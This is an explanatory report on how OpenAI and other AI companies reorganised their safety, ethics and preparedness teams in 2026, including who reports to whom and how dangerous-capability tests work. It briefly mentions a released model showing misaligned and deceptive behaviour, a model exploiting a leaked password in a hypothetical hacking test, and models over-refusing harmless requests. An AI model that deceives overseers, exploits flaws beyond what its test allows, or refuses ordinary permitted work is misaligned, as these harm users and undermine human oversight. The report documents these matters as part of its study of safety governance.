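Microsoft used the argument for many owners when it reduced its Ethics and Society team, which helped product groups apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation in October 2022 had left about seven. An executive had told the staff that more of the work would move into individual product teams, and that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during a wider round of 10,000 job cuts.

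Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI as the central owner of company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams. Former members of Ethics and Society told Platformer that their job had been to show product teams how to apply those rules, and to write rules where none existed.

The team had not always prevailed while it existed. It had warned in writing that Microsoft's Bing image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had suggested blocking prompts that named living artists, but others decided how to respond. Employees said Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without that safeguard. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

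Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most of the team's members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI. Earlier that year, Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before carrying out its plans. Moving its members closer to the products could have given them more influence, or made it harder for them to object.

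The summary at the head of 波波夫's essay favours the second explanation. According to the summary, Meta broke up the team to develop language models faster, and ethics review became a rubber stamp, but it gives no example of a review that changed. It also criticises both ways of organising ethics, because decentralised responsibility weakens dedicated oversight and ethicists have prestige without real power, in its view. Meta had elements of both after 2023, since it no longer had the team but kept Bakalar as chief ethicist.

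### Philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers as their systems become more powerful and humanlike, according to the Financial Times. Two of OpenAI's main competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have given philosophers different kinds of work.

At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads work on the character of Claude, the company's AI model. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls Claude's constitution, a long document about how the model should behave and why. It named Askell as the main author and credited another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, with significant parts. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so these philosophers help to build the model as well as advise the people who build it.

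This is close to the applied ethics that Bakalar favoured. It also combines the two arrangements, because a specialist has a named responsibility in making the model. Anthropic's constitution treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain, so if Claude began telling users that it was conscious, Anthropic could compare its answers with a written position. But writing that position does not give a philosopher the authority to hold back a release.

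Google DeepMind has put more of its philosophical work into research. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the company, led a large group of authors on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report on systems that act on a user's behalf. The report examines manipulation, trust and the effects of making an assistant seem human, topics that overlap with Bakalar's work on how people interact with AI. Such research can look further ahead than the next product, but product teams still have to read it and act on it.

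In April 2025 Google DeepMind described a separate internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, that assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The company's chief operating officer and a senior director of responsibility chaired it. A researcher with an ethical objection would therefore have a standing committee to take it to.

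## Joshua Achiam and the end of the Mission Alignment team

In early 2026, OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, another small group whose work covered the whole company. The team promoted OpenAI's stated mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, then became the company's "chief futurist". He left in July, the same month as Bakalar, and Axios counted his exit among the departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. He had spent years as a safety researcher, but his last two jobs at the company were about AI's effects on the world.

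### From safe exploration to the company's mission

Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering because he hoped to help people travel faster than light. In a talk on OpenAI's public forum, transcribed in *Event Replay* (2026), he recalled deciding that AI might be a better way to attack such problems. He began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, joined OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017 and became a full-time safety researcher that December. Achiam writes on his website that he finished the doctorate in 2021 and worked mostly on safe exploration.

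A reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error, repeating the actions that earn it a reward. To find good actions, it has to try unfamiliar ones, some of which could injure people outside a simulation. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to avoid harmful mistakes during learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

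*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed a standard way to state the problem. The system maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, such as the number of collisions, below a fixed limit. If a designer instead subtracts points for each collision and sets the penalty too low, the system will learn to crash whenever crashing raises its total score. A fixed limit means the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but somebody still has to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

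Achiam became more interested in that decision. He told the forum that some safety questions have no algorithmic answer and depend on "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". People would discuss which outcomes they could accept, and engineers would turn the results into specifications and build them into the technology. Bakalar wanted the public to help choose a model's values in much the same way.

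### What the Mission Alignment team did

Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two key researchers announced their departures the same day. Altman's message, quoted in Lokmat Times, also covered several other appointments. Achiam was to work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

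Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting that mission. Achiam's biography on the OpenAI forum similarly says he supported the company in "defining and evangelizing" it. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a team that explained the mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, but adds that the team was also meant to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. That second task sounds more like oversight. Altman's mention of culture is some evidence that the team had this task, although he didn't say what the team could do if it found an inconsistency.

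By his own account, Achiam's work as head of Mission Alignment covered how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and which new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks. In October 2025 he gave a talk, *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, at the Curve conference. The work on new risks was the most closely related to the Preparedness Framework, because a risk has to be identified before anyone can set a threshold for it. But in the forum talk he gave no example of a decision or a product that the team had changed.

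### Whether it succeeded Superalignment

Some readers took Mission Alignment for the successor to Superalignment, the technical team that OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. This is easy to believe because Altman announced the new team only four months later, both names contain "alignment", and Achiam had a background in safety research.

The two teams used the word "alignment" differently, however. Superalignment was trying to make very capable models follow human intentions, while Mission Alignment was concerned with whether OpenAI and its technology served the company's mission. A model could follow its developers' instructions perfectly while the company sold it in ways that benefited only a few people, and better training methods would not solve that. A company with an admirable mission could also lose control of its model.

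Press coverage of the disbanding blurred this difference. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (11 February 2026) explained the team's work by quoting OpenAI's Alignment Research blog and a job advertisement for the Alignment team. Both describe a separate group of researchers who develop ways to make models follow human intent, including in adversarial situations. The article also called Achiam the former head of the "Alignment team". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, likewise said the team's job was about the company's AI models. A reader of either article could easily conclude that OpenAI had just closed its main technical alignment group.

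AGI Readiness, the team that advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for advanced AI, is a closer match in subject. It didn't close until October 2024, so it briefly overlapped with Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment may have taken over some of its questions, but there is no evidence that OpenAI created Mission Alignment as a replacement.

### The disbanding

Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks" and transferred its seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments but said six or seven people were affected. The discrepancy may depend on whether Achiam is counted.

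OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new teams. This is plausible for much of the team's work, since an employee can explain the effects of AI to the public from a policy or communications department. It is harder to see how seven people in different departments, under new managers with other priorities, would check whether the company as a whole was keeping to its mission, if that was ever part of the job. OpenAI's later statement that ethics had no single owner has the same weakness.

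The loss for technical safety was probably small, because the team's seven people were a tiny part of OpenAI's staff and the Alignment research team was a separate group. But the company lost a team whose leader had a mandate from the chief executive to work across departments, and Achiam had only one named colleague in his next job.

### What a chief futurist was meant to do

In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam wrote that he would support the mission by "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". His colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. They planned to publish research and essays and to consult outside experts. Achiam told the forum that he hoped to publish a detailed piece about every two weeks on the social, economic, scientific or security effects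 of AI.

One theme was how AI might combine with developments in other fields. Achiam compared AI to the World Wide Web, which brought online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns. The web also helped create a market for commercial satellite images, which let private firms see what only military intelligence could see before. Few people could have predicted these effects by studying the web alone.

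He was also interested in test-time compute, which means giving a model more computing power so it can work on a question for longer. He compared two chess programs, one looking ten moves ahead and the other five. The first will probably always win. If the same holds for military or diplomatic strategy, a country with far more computing power will get better advice than its rival. Each country then has a reason to match or exceed the other's supply of chips, and one that is falling behind may feel threatened. Achiam wanted research on how to calm such a crisis, similar to the work on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s.

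The chess comparison assumes that extra thinking keeps improving the answer. In chess the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, whereas governments work with poor information about each other's intentions. If missing information was the main problem, more computing power would help less. Achiam accepted that turning very long thinking into better results would take more research, though he expected this to happen eventually.

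He also co-wrote a paper on AI and international security with his OpenAI colleagues Pruet, Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. It argued that the wide disagreement about how fast AI will advance is a strategic risk, because governments with very different expectations are more likely to miscalculate. In April 2026 he discussed superintelligence with Altman and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet at OpenAI's forum, on the day the company released a policy blueprint on the subject.

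Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Achiam called the job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, an entry in a live blog of the trial. 秦 (2026) reported in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* that Achiam also testified that Musk had once called him a jackass in an argument over AI safety, and that he afterwards received a gold trophy of a jackass.

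### Whether he could hold back a release

In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) claimed that OpenAI had moved Achiam to a post without real power, away from day-to-day product safety. According to 吕, he no longer had the right to review new products before launch.

The article gives no source for this, and there is no good evidence that he ever had such a right. Neither Altman's announcement nor Achiam's account of his work as head of Mission Alignment mentions product reviews. The Preparedness Framework set out who reviewed the riskiest models and gave the head of Mission Alignment no role in those reviews.

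Achiam may have sat on the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviewed those models, though 吕 does not say that he did. As a member, he could have advised against a release but not stopped one. He may also have reviewed products informally, as senior employees often do. Losing that informal influence would still matter, but it is different from losing a formal power.

As chief futurist, Achiam had some informal influence. He told the forum that the role was "novel and experimental", and that he liked to join the company's discussions about how its technology would affect the world, give his "two cents" and argue for the public interest. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed also relied on persuasion, but many of them at least worked with particular product teams. Achiam described a week of reading, writing, talking to experts and joining internal discussions.

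### His departure in July 2026

Achiam announced on 7 July 2026 that he was leaving, the same week that Johannes Heidecke's exit became known. 秦 dates the post 8 July, which is correct in Beijing time. 吕's article appeared at 8.11 that morning in Beijing, when it was still the afternoon of 7 July in California. Some websites wrongly give 1 July. Achiam's last day was 24 July, less than six months after he became chief futurist and about nine years after he joined as an intern.

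In the post, as 秦 reports it, Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving. He had been thinking about it for a long time, and the moment felt right. He wrote that the world had now glimpsed the secret of what AI could become, so he could also work for the mission outside a frontier laboratory. He still expected AI to make a peaceful and extraordinarily prosperous future possible, and he ended the post with a dedication to safe AGI.

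This explanation fits the course of his career. Researchers who want to test safety methods on the most advanced models usually have to work for a company that owns them. Achiam's later work needed much less access to those models, because someone can study social safety nets or the risk of war from a university or think tank. Outside OpenAI he would also be freer to criticise it.

吕 saw the departure as a sign of a widening split between safety and commerce, and cited unnamed people in the industry who thought preparations for a stock market listing were eroding OpenAI's original values. Achiam's friendly farewell post contains no such complaint. He may have disagreed privately, but inferring that would require other evidence. The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the announcement because it began three days later, on 10 July.

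### Dean Ball and Strategic Futures

Neither 吕 nor 秦 could name a successor on 8 July, but two days earlier Dean Ball had started work at OpenAI as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, whose subjects overlapped with Achiam's. Ball had been an adviser in the Trump White House and co-wrote its AI Action Plan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Ball had worked at the foundation, a think tank, and kept an affiliation with it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government.

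When Ball announced the move, he said his team would work on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, AI's effect on jobs, and relations between AI laboratories, governments and society (Awesome Capital, *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role*, 2026). Achiam had worked on most of these. But Ball's team was also meant to make policy, both by proposing legislation and by working on what he called "internal governance within the lab". The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks moves between government and industry, quotes him on this. The team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

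The dates make it doubtful that Ball was Achiam's replacement. Ball announced his job on 18 June, nearly three weeks before Achiam said he was leaving, and the two overlapped at OpenAI from 6 to 24 July. OpenAI may have known in June that Achiam would go, or it may have wanted a policy team whether or not he stayed. It did not present Ball as the next chief futurist. If Achiam handed over any work during those weeks, neither he nor the company announced it.

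Ball's internal governance work could bring him closer to decisions about models than Achiam had been, because someone who helps write a company's rules can influence many releases without voting on any of them. The team's first public project was a blog, which Ball launched on 20 August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). The blog's central question is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency. Ball opened with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back the "encroaching spirit of power", which applies to a company's written safety rules as well as to constitutions. The blog carries a notice that its posts express their authors' views, not OpenAI's.

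### What Achiam has done since

Achiam did not say in his farewell post where he was going. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 4 August, still introduced him as OpenAI's chief futurist. He and the interviewer, Theo Jaffee, had probably recorded it before he left. They discussed state-sponsored hacking and what happens when AI finds security flaws faster than people can fix them. Achiam also argued that society may already have entered the era of AGI without fully recognising it. In February he had told the OpenAI forum that within a couple of years people would look back and agree that the threshold had been crossed, though they might struggle to say when.

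## Johannes Heidecke and the merger of safety with research

Johannes Heidecke told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving in the same week that Achiam announced his exit. Heidecke's job was much closer to the company's products than Achiam's or Bakalar's. He ran Safety Systems, which assessed the risks of OpenAI's models before release and worked to reduce them. Zeff (2026) broke the news of his departure for WIRED on 10 July, in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. OpenAI had just reorganised its safety teams to report to an executive who was also responsible for research.

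### Heidecke's work in Safety Systems

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. In 2024 he took over Safety Systems from Lilian Weng, who left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with other OpenAI researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* says he held the job for two years, but it was probably closer to 20 months. Weng's LinkedIn profile dates her exit to November 2024, according to *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of a Business Insider report.

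The Next Web lists model alignment, rule-based rewards and preparedness evaluations among Heidecke's areas of work. Rule-based rewards are used to change a model's behavior during training. Preparedness evaluations test for dangerous capabilities under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI researchers including Heidecke, Weng and Achiam described the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Developers often train a chatbot by asking people to compare its answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they prefer. But these people may misread the company's safety policy, and the company may need new comparisons whenever the policy changes.

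With rule-based rewards, staff break the policy into short statements that can be true or false of an answer. If the policy for requests to help with a crime is to refuse with a brief apology and no lecture, the statements could be "the answer refuses", "the answer apologises" and "the answer judges the user". A second language model reads each answer and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The training software combines these estimates into a score, which goes up for a refusal and down for a lecture, and adds it to the usual score for helpfulness. Over many rounds, the chatbot learns to give answers with a higher total score.

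The researchers measured how often a model avoided unsafe answers and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests, and combined the two into one score. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, while one trained on human feedback refused too many harmless requests and scored 91.7.

Safety staff can only use this method if they have a say in how the company trains the model. If they first see a model after training, they can report that it lectures its users, but someone then has to retrain it. People who test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help make a biological weapon, need access to the model, but they don't need to have helped build it, and their judgement may be more reliable if they didn't. Safety Systems did both kinds of work, so any change to its place in the company was likely to help one and risk harming the other.

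### The new reporting line

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the reorganisation in a memo to staff that Zeff saw. Most other early reports, including Wong's *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, relied on Zeff's account. OpenAI confirmed the main changes through Chen's statements to WIRED and Business Insider.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
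| Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain (interim) |
| Manager of the head of Safety Systems | Not reported | Mia Glaese |
| Glaese's role | Vice president of research and head of alignment | Vice president of research and safety |

Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article critical of the change. Jain previously led safety teams at OpenAI.

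The reports do not name Heidecke's manager before the merger, so it is hard to judge how much changed. If he already reported to Chen, the merger only put one more manager between Safety Systems and the chief research officer. If he reported to Sam Altman or to an executive outside research, Safety Systems also lost a reporting line to the top of the company that did not run through research.

Some coverage made the change sound larger or newer than it was. OpenAI kept the post of head of Safety Systems and gave it to Jain for the time being, but *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, by Jackson Chen (2026) for Engadget, said in its summary line that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. The Next Web called Glaese's position "a newly created role", but Business Insider listed the same title, vice president of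 research and safety, for Weng. OpenAI had therefore combined the two subjects in one executive's job by 2024.

The published parts of the memo did not change the formal procedure for releasing a dangerous model. When OpenAI restructured its safety organisation in 2025, a spokesperson said it had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. That committee would still review the test results and advise the company's leaders, regardless of who managed the testers.

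However, the merger may have affected the procedure indirectly, because the leader of the safety organisation helps oversee the Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether Jain, who held her post only temporarily, or Glaese, who was also responsible for research, took on this duty after Heidecke.

### Heidecke's exit

Heidecke had made no public statement by 13 July, three days after the news broke. OpenAI told Business Insider that he decided to leave while the company was bringing safety work closer to the rest of its research, but that does not explain why he left. He may have disliked the new arrangement or lost authority under it, or he may have wanted to leave after five years and chosen a convenient moment. The evidence does not establish the Free Press Journal's claim that his departure stemmed from the reorganisation.

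The Hugging Face break-in cannot have been the reason, because Heidecke told staff he was leaving before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

Mark Chen was the only colleague whose public comments appeared in the early coverage. He thanked Heidecke for his contributions and said he was excited about the next chapter under Glaese. Outsiders joked about the turnover. According to IT之家, the AI analyst Andrew Curran compared the job to a cursed post in the Harry Potter books. Gizmodo compared OpenAI's safety leaders to the drummers in the spoof rock band Spinal Tap.

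Heidecke's last day is uncertain. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* puts his departure at the end of July, but neither Zeff nor The Next Web gives a date. Some summaries give 24 July, which was Achiam's last day. If Heidecke stayed until the end of the month, he was still at OpenAI when it discovered its part in the break-in. None of these reports names a new employer, and it is unclear what he has done since.

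### The case for integration

"We are training models at a much faster cadence," Chen wrote in the memo, adding that release cycles had become much shorter as a result. He thought this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

A company that releases one large model a year can give a separate safety team months to test it. If it releases a model every few weeks, the team may still be testing one model while researchers train the next, which may already have the same faults. The testers therefore need to know what the researchers are changing while the work is under way. Chen told WIRED that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A spokesperson told Business Insider that OpenAI could make good safety decisions only if it understood what its models could do, and good research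 decisions only if it understood their effects on safety.

The Hugging Face incident supports Chen's complaint about coordination, although he wrote the memo before OpenAI knew of its role in the break-in. OpenAI's leaders failed to connect the warning signs of late May and early July. A manager responsible for both safety and research might have connected them, but the merger would have made little difference if the people involved already worked in the same part of the company.

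Glaese also had a background in safety. Before joining OpenAI, she was lead author on *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a DeepMind paper about a chatbot called Sparrow. Her team gave Sparrow specific rules, asked people to try to make it break them, and used the results in training. Rule-based rewards apply a similar idea, but a language model does much of the judging. Glaese therefore understood the safety work she was taking over, and she could order changes to both it and the research. Heidecke, as head of Safety Systems alone, would have had to persuade the research teams to make changes.

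### The case for independence

According to The Next Web, unnamed critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A manager influences pay, promotion, staffing and access to computing power. If the same manager also has to deliver new models on time, a safety researcher who asks for a delay makes that manager's other job harder. This could matter even if Glaese were careful about safety, because her staff might learn which objections were welcome.

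Suppose a tester finds, a week before a launch, that a model may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The tester wants a laboratory study that would take a month. If safety and research were separate departments, their heads would take the disagreement to a more senior executive, who would hear both sides. A single head of both might settle it in an afternoon. That quick decision could be good, because the head knows the model and the risk. But if the head chose to launch, the tester or the interim safety chief would have to challenge the decision by appealing to someone above their own manager. The Safety Advisory Group could still ask for the study if someone told it about the doubt.

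Chen's reasons for the merger can also support keeping safety separate. When a company trains and releases models faster, its researchers have less time to deal with objections and more reason to resent them, so safety staff may need more protection. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* says Chen's sentence about faster training "deserves careful reading". The Hugging Face incident is another argument for independence, since OpenAI's usual monitoring was not running on the test. A safety team with the power to refuse the test might have insisted on monitoring first.

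OpenAI's own history gives some reason to doubt that closeness to research brings influence. The chief scientist co-led the Superalignment team, yet the team reportedly received far less computing power than it was promised. Separation is also risky, because even a fully independent safety department can learn about a problem too late to do anything except object if researchers rarely consult it.

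Early influence and the power to stop a release are compatible because different people can have them. A company could put the staff who write training rewards inside its research teams and have the staff who test for dangerous capabilities report to someone outside research. OpenAI placed Safety Systems as a whole under Glaese. The critics' argument is stronger against moving the testers there than against moving the people who help with training.

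### What would show whether the merger worked

On Gizmodo's generous reading of the change, a young industry is still learning where in the process its safety checks belong, so that "today’s sensible safety test procedure is tomorrow’s unnecessary bottleneck". On a less generous reading, OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster and afterwards described the cuts as integration. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this.

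Tracing individual objections would show the merger's effects better than counting delayed launches. Launches could run on time because safety staff had fixed problems early, or because nobody dared to object. A record of each objection would need to include when a safety researcher first raised it, who heard it, and whether the model, its safeguards or the launch date changed. Safety staff would raise problems earlier and change more of what happens in training if the merger worked as Chen intended. If the critics were right, safety staff would raise fewer serious objections near a launch, or lose more of the resulting arguments, even when a model had done badly in tests.

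An investigator would need the same records from before July for comparison. Release cycles were already getting shorter, which leaves less time for testing no matter whom the testers report to.

GPT-5.6 came out too early to be a fair test of the new structure. Zeff reported that OpenAI launched it the week Heidecke told staff he was leaving, and that the company said it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Researchers must have done most of the training and testing before the new structure could have had much effect, so if releasing the model was a mistake, the earlier structure had failed to prevent it.

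An open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 gives some evidence from inside the company about the first three months after the merger. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that staff had been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the dismissals, which they feared had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

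The researchers had good reason to describe any damage to independence they had noticed, and they did not blame the merger. Balesni had also discussed his work directly with board members and senior executives, so at least some safety staff could reach people above Glaese and Chen. The researchers' account is therefore modest evidence that the new reporting line had not stopped people from objecting, but it does not show that an objection could delay a release. Korbak and colleagues also thought that unclear rules and the fear of sudden dismissal could silence safety staff, and a separate reporting line would not protect them from either.

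Outside assessors may be able to find out whether managers act on objections from safety staff. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded assessors, examining the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. The assessors could learn how managers respond to objections if they can speak freely with safety staff and the subject falls within the scope they have agreed with OpenAI. They do not depend on Glaese or Chen for promotion, although OpenAI controls their access.

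### Changes after July

OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke when Jain took over. It is unclear whether she or someone else later got the job, or whether Safety Systems still reported to Glaese in December.

In mid-August Axios, citing WIRED, reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of "a messy reorganization". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI was disputing that report by 18 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI changed how it organised its tests for catastrophic risk twice in July, first through the merger and then by disbanding the team.

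## Sandhini Agarwal's exit and the dispute over the Preparedness team

Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in July 2026. She had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews tests of the company's most dangerous models and recommends safeguards. The Preparedness team carried out those tests. OpenAI denied reports that it had disbanded the team.

### Agarwal and the Safety Advisory Group

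By April 2025, Agarwal had worked at OpenAI for five years and chaired the group for two months. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary.

OpenAI's leaders had formal authority over those decisions, and the group only advised them. But an executive who rejected the advice would have been overruling the people who had studied the evidence, so the group's chair could still influence a decision.

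Axios reported in one sentence that Agarwal, who "previously led AI safety teams" at OpenAI, left in July. Neither she nor OpenAI seems to have given a public reason. Her exit drew far less attention than Bakalar's, although her work on the committee was much closer to the decision to release a dangerous model.

She may no longer have been the committee's chair when she left. Her one-year term began around February 2025, so it would have ended around February 2026 unless OpenAI reappointed her.

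It is also unclear who leads the group now. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not list the group's members, and Obsolete learned from the spokesperson that Agarwal was chair. The group still existed in October 2026, when Korbak and colleagues addressed their open letter to it.

### How a test becomes a risk level

Obsolete dates the Preparedness team to December 2023, the month OpenAI introduced the first version of the framework. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. At first it covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

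The framework describes its thresholds in words, and testers have to turn them into something they can measure. For a High rating in cybersecurity, someone has to decide what counts as a "reasonably well-defended" target and how often the model has to succeed.

In a hypothetical example, the team builds ten simulated company networks, each with up-to-date software and a hidden file to steal. The testers give common hacking tools to a version of the model that almost never refuses, then let it attack each network 20 times without help. They count a network as breached if a single attempt succeeds, because a real attacker can also keep trying. They decide in advance that six breached networks would suggest a High capability.

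The model breaks seven networks. But when the testers read the logs, they find that two of the networks had a password left in a public folder by mistake, and the model used it. Without those two, the score is five, which is below the threshold. The testers also notice that the model ran out of time when it was close to breaking the other three. They fix the mistakes, allow more time and run the test again, and the model breaks eight.

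The team reports both results to the Safety Advisory Group and explains why it trusts the second. The group could ask outside experts to repeat the work. If satisfied, it concludes that the model has reached High, and the company's leaders decide what to do about the group's advice. The first score matched the right level partly by accident, and a tester who had only removed the two faulty networks would have rated the model too low. Avoiding that error required people who understood both the attacks and the model.

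GPT-5.6 is a real case of what a High rating leads to. OpenAI said it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, that rating is supposed to trigger four kinds of protection:

- tighter security controls
- safeguards against misuse by outsiders after release
- protection against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour when staff use the model heavily for research
- help for other cybersecurity teams in defending against similar threats

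Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly set up the protection for internal use. "Treating" a model as High is also a weaker claim than finding that it is High, since a company can apply the safeguards as a precaution while tests are inconclusive.

A rating also depends on which version of the model the testers use. OpenAI had promised to test versions with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering, which would give a better idea of what a well-resourced group could do with the model. It dropped the promise in version 2 of the framework. Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" to see the update but criticised OpenAI for "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

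Testers also need time to find their own mistakes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous". A team with a few days could run the hypothetical test above, but it might have to report the first score without checking for mistakes.

### The heads of Preparedness

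The team changed leaders often.

| Head | Period | Next job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Until July 2024 | Work on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about late March 2025 | Intern on a team applying AI to health care |
| Unclear | About late March 2025 to February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Work on AI that improves itself |

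Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed jobs without a public announcement, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee found the move particularly alarming and told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". Under Candela, Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. Candela helped prepare version 2 of the framework but gave up the post about three weeks before its release.

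OpenAI's spokesperson said in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with some focusing on capabilities, some on evaluations and some on safeguards. Ten months later, the company hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He may have had his own staff or mostly coordinated people on other teams. If he was mostly a coordinator, OpenAI had less of a team to disband in July 2026.

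### What the Financial Times reported and what OpenAI denied

The Financial Times reported on 14 August that OpenAI had given the Preparedness team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risks and cybersecurity. The Next Web noted in its article on the report that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Jain had become interim head of Safety Systems in July. The spokesperson may have left out "interim" because she now had the job permanently, or just as shorthand.

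In both accounts, the work continues, and OpenAI has divided it by subject among senior people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also acknowledged a restructuring. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether there is still a Preparedness team. If Jain manages three groups of specialists who meet regularly, share a budget and still consider themselves one team, OpenAI's denial is correct. If the specialists sit in separate teams with other work to do and have only Jain in common, the Financial Times is right, because people who share a senior manager are not necessarily a team. The spokesperson's statement is compatible with either arrangement.

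Scandinaro's move to other work slightly supports the newspaper's account. OpenAI named no new head of Preparedness, only Jain, whose responsibilities were much broader. But the company had gone without a publicly known head of Preparedness for most of 2025 and still described the work as continuing.

No later statement seems to have settled the dispute, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. A list of who did the Preparedness work in June and in September, and who managed them, would probably resolve it.

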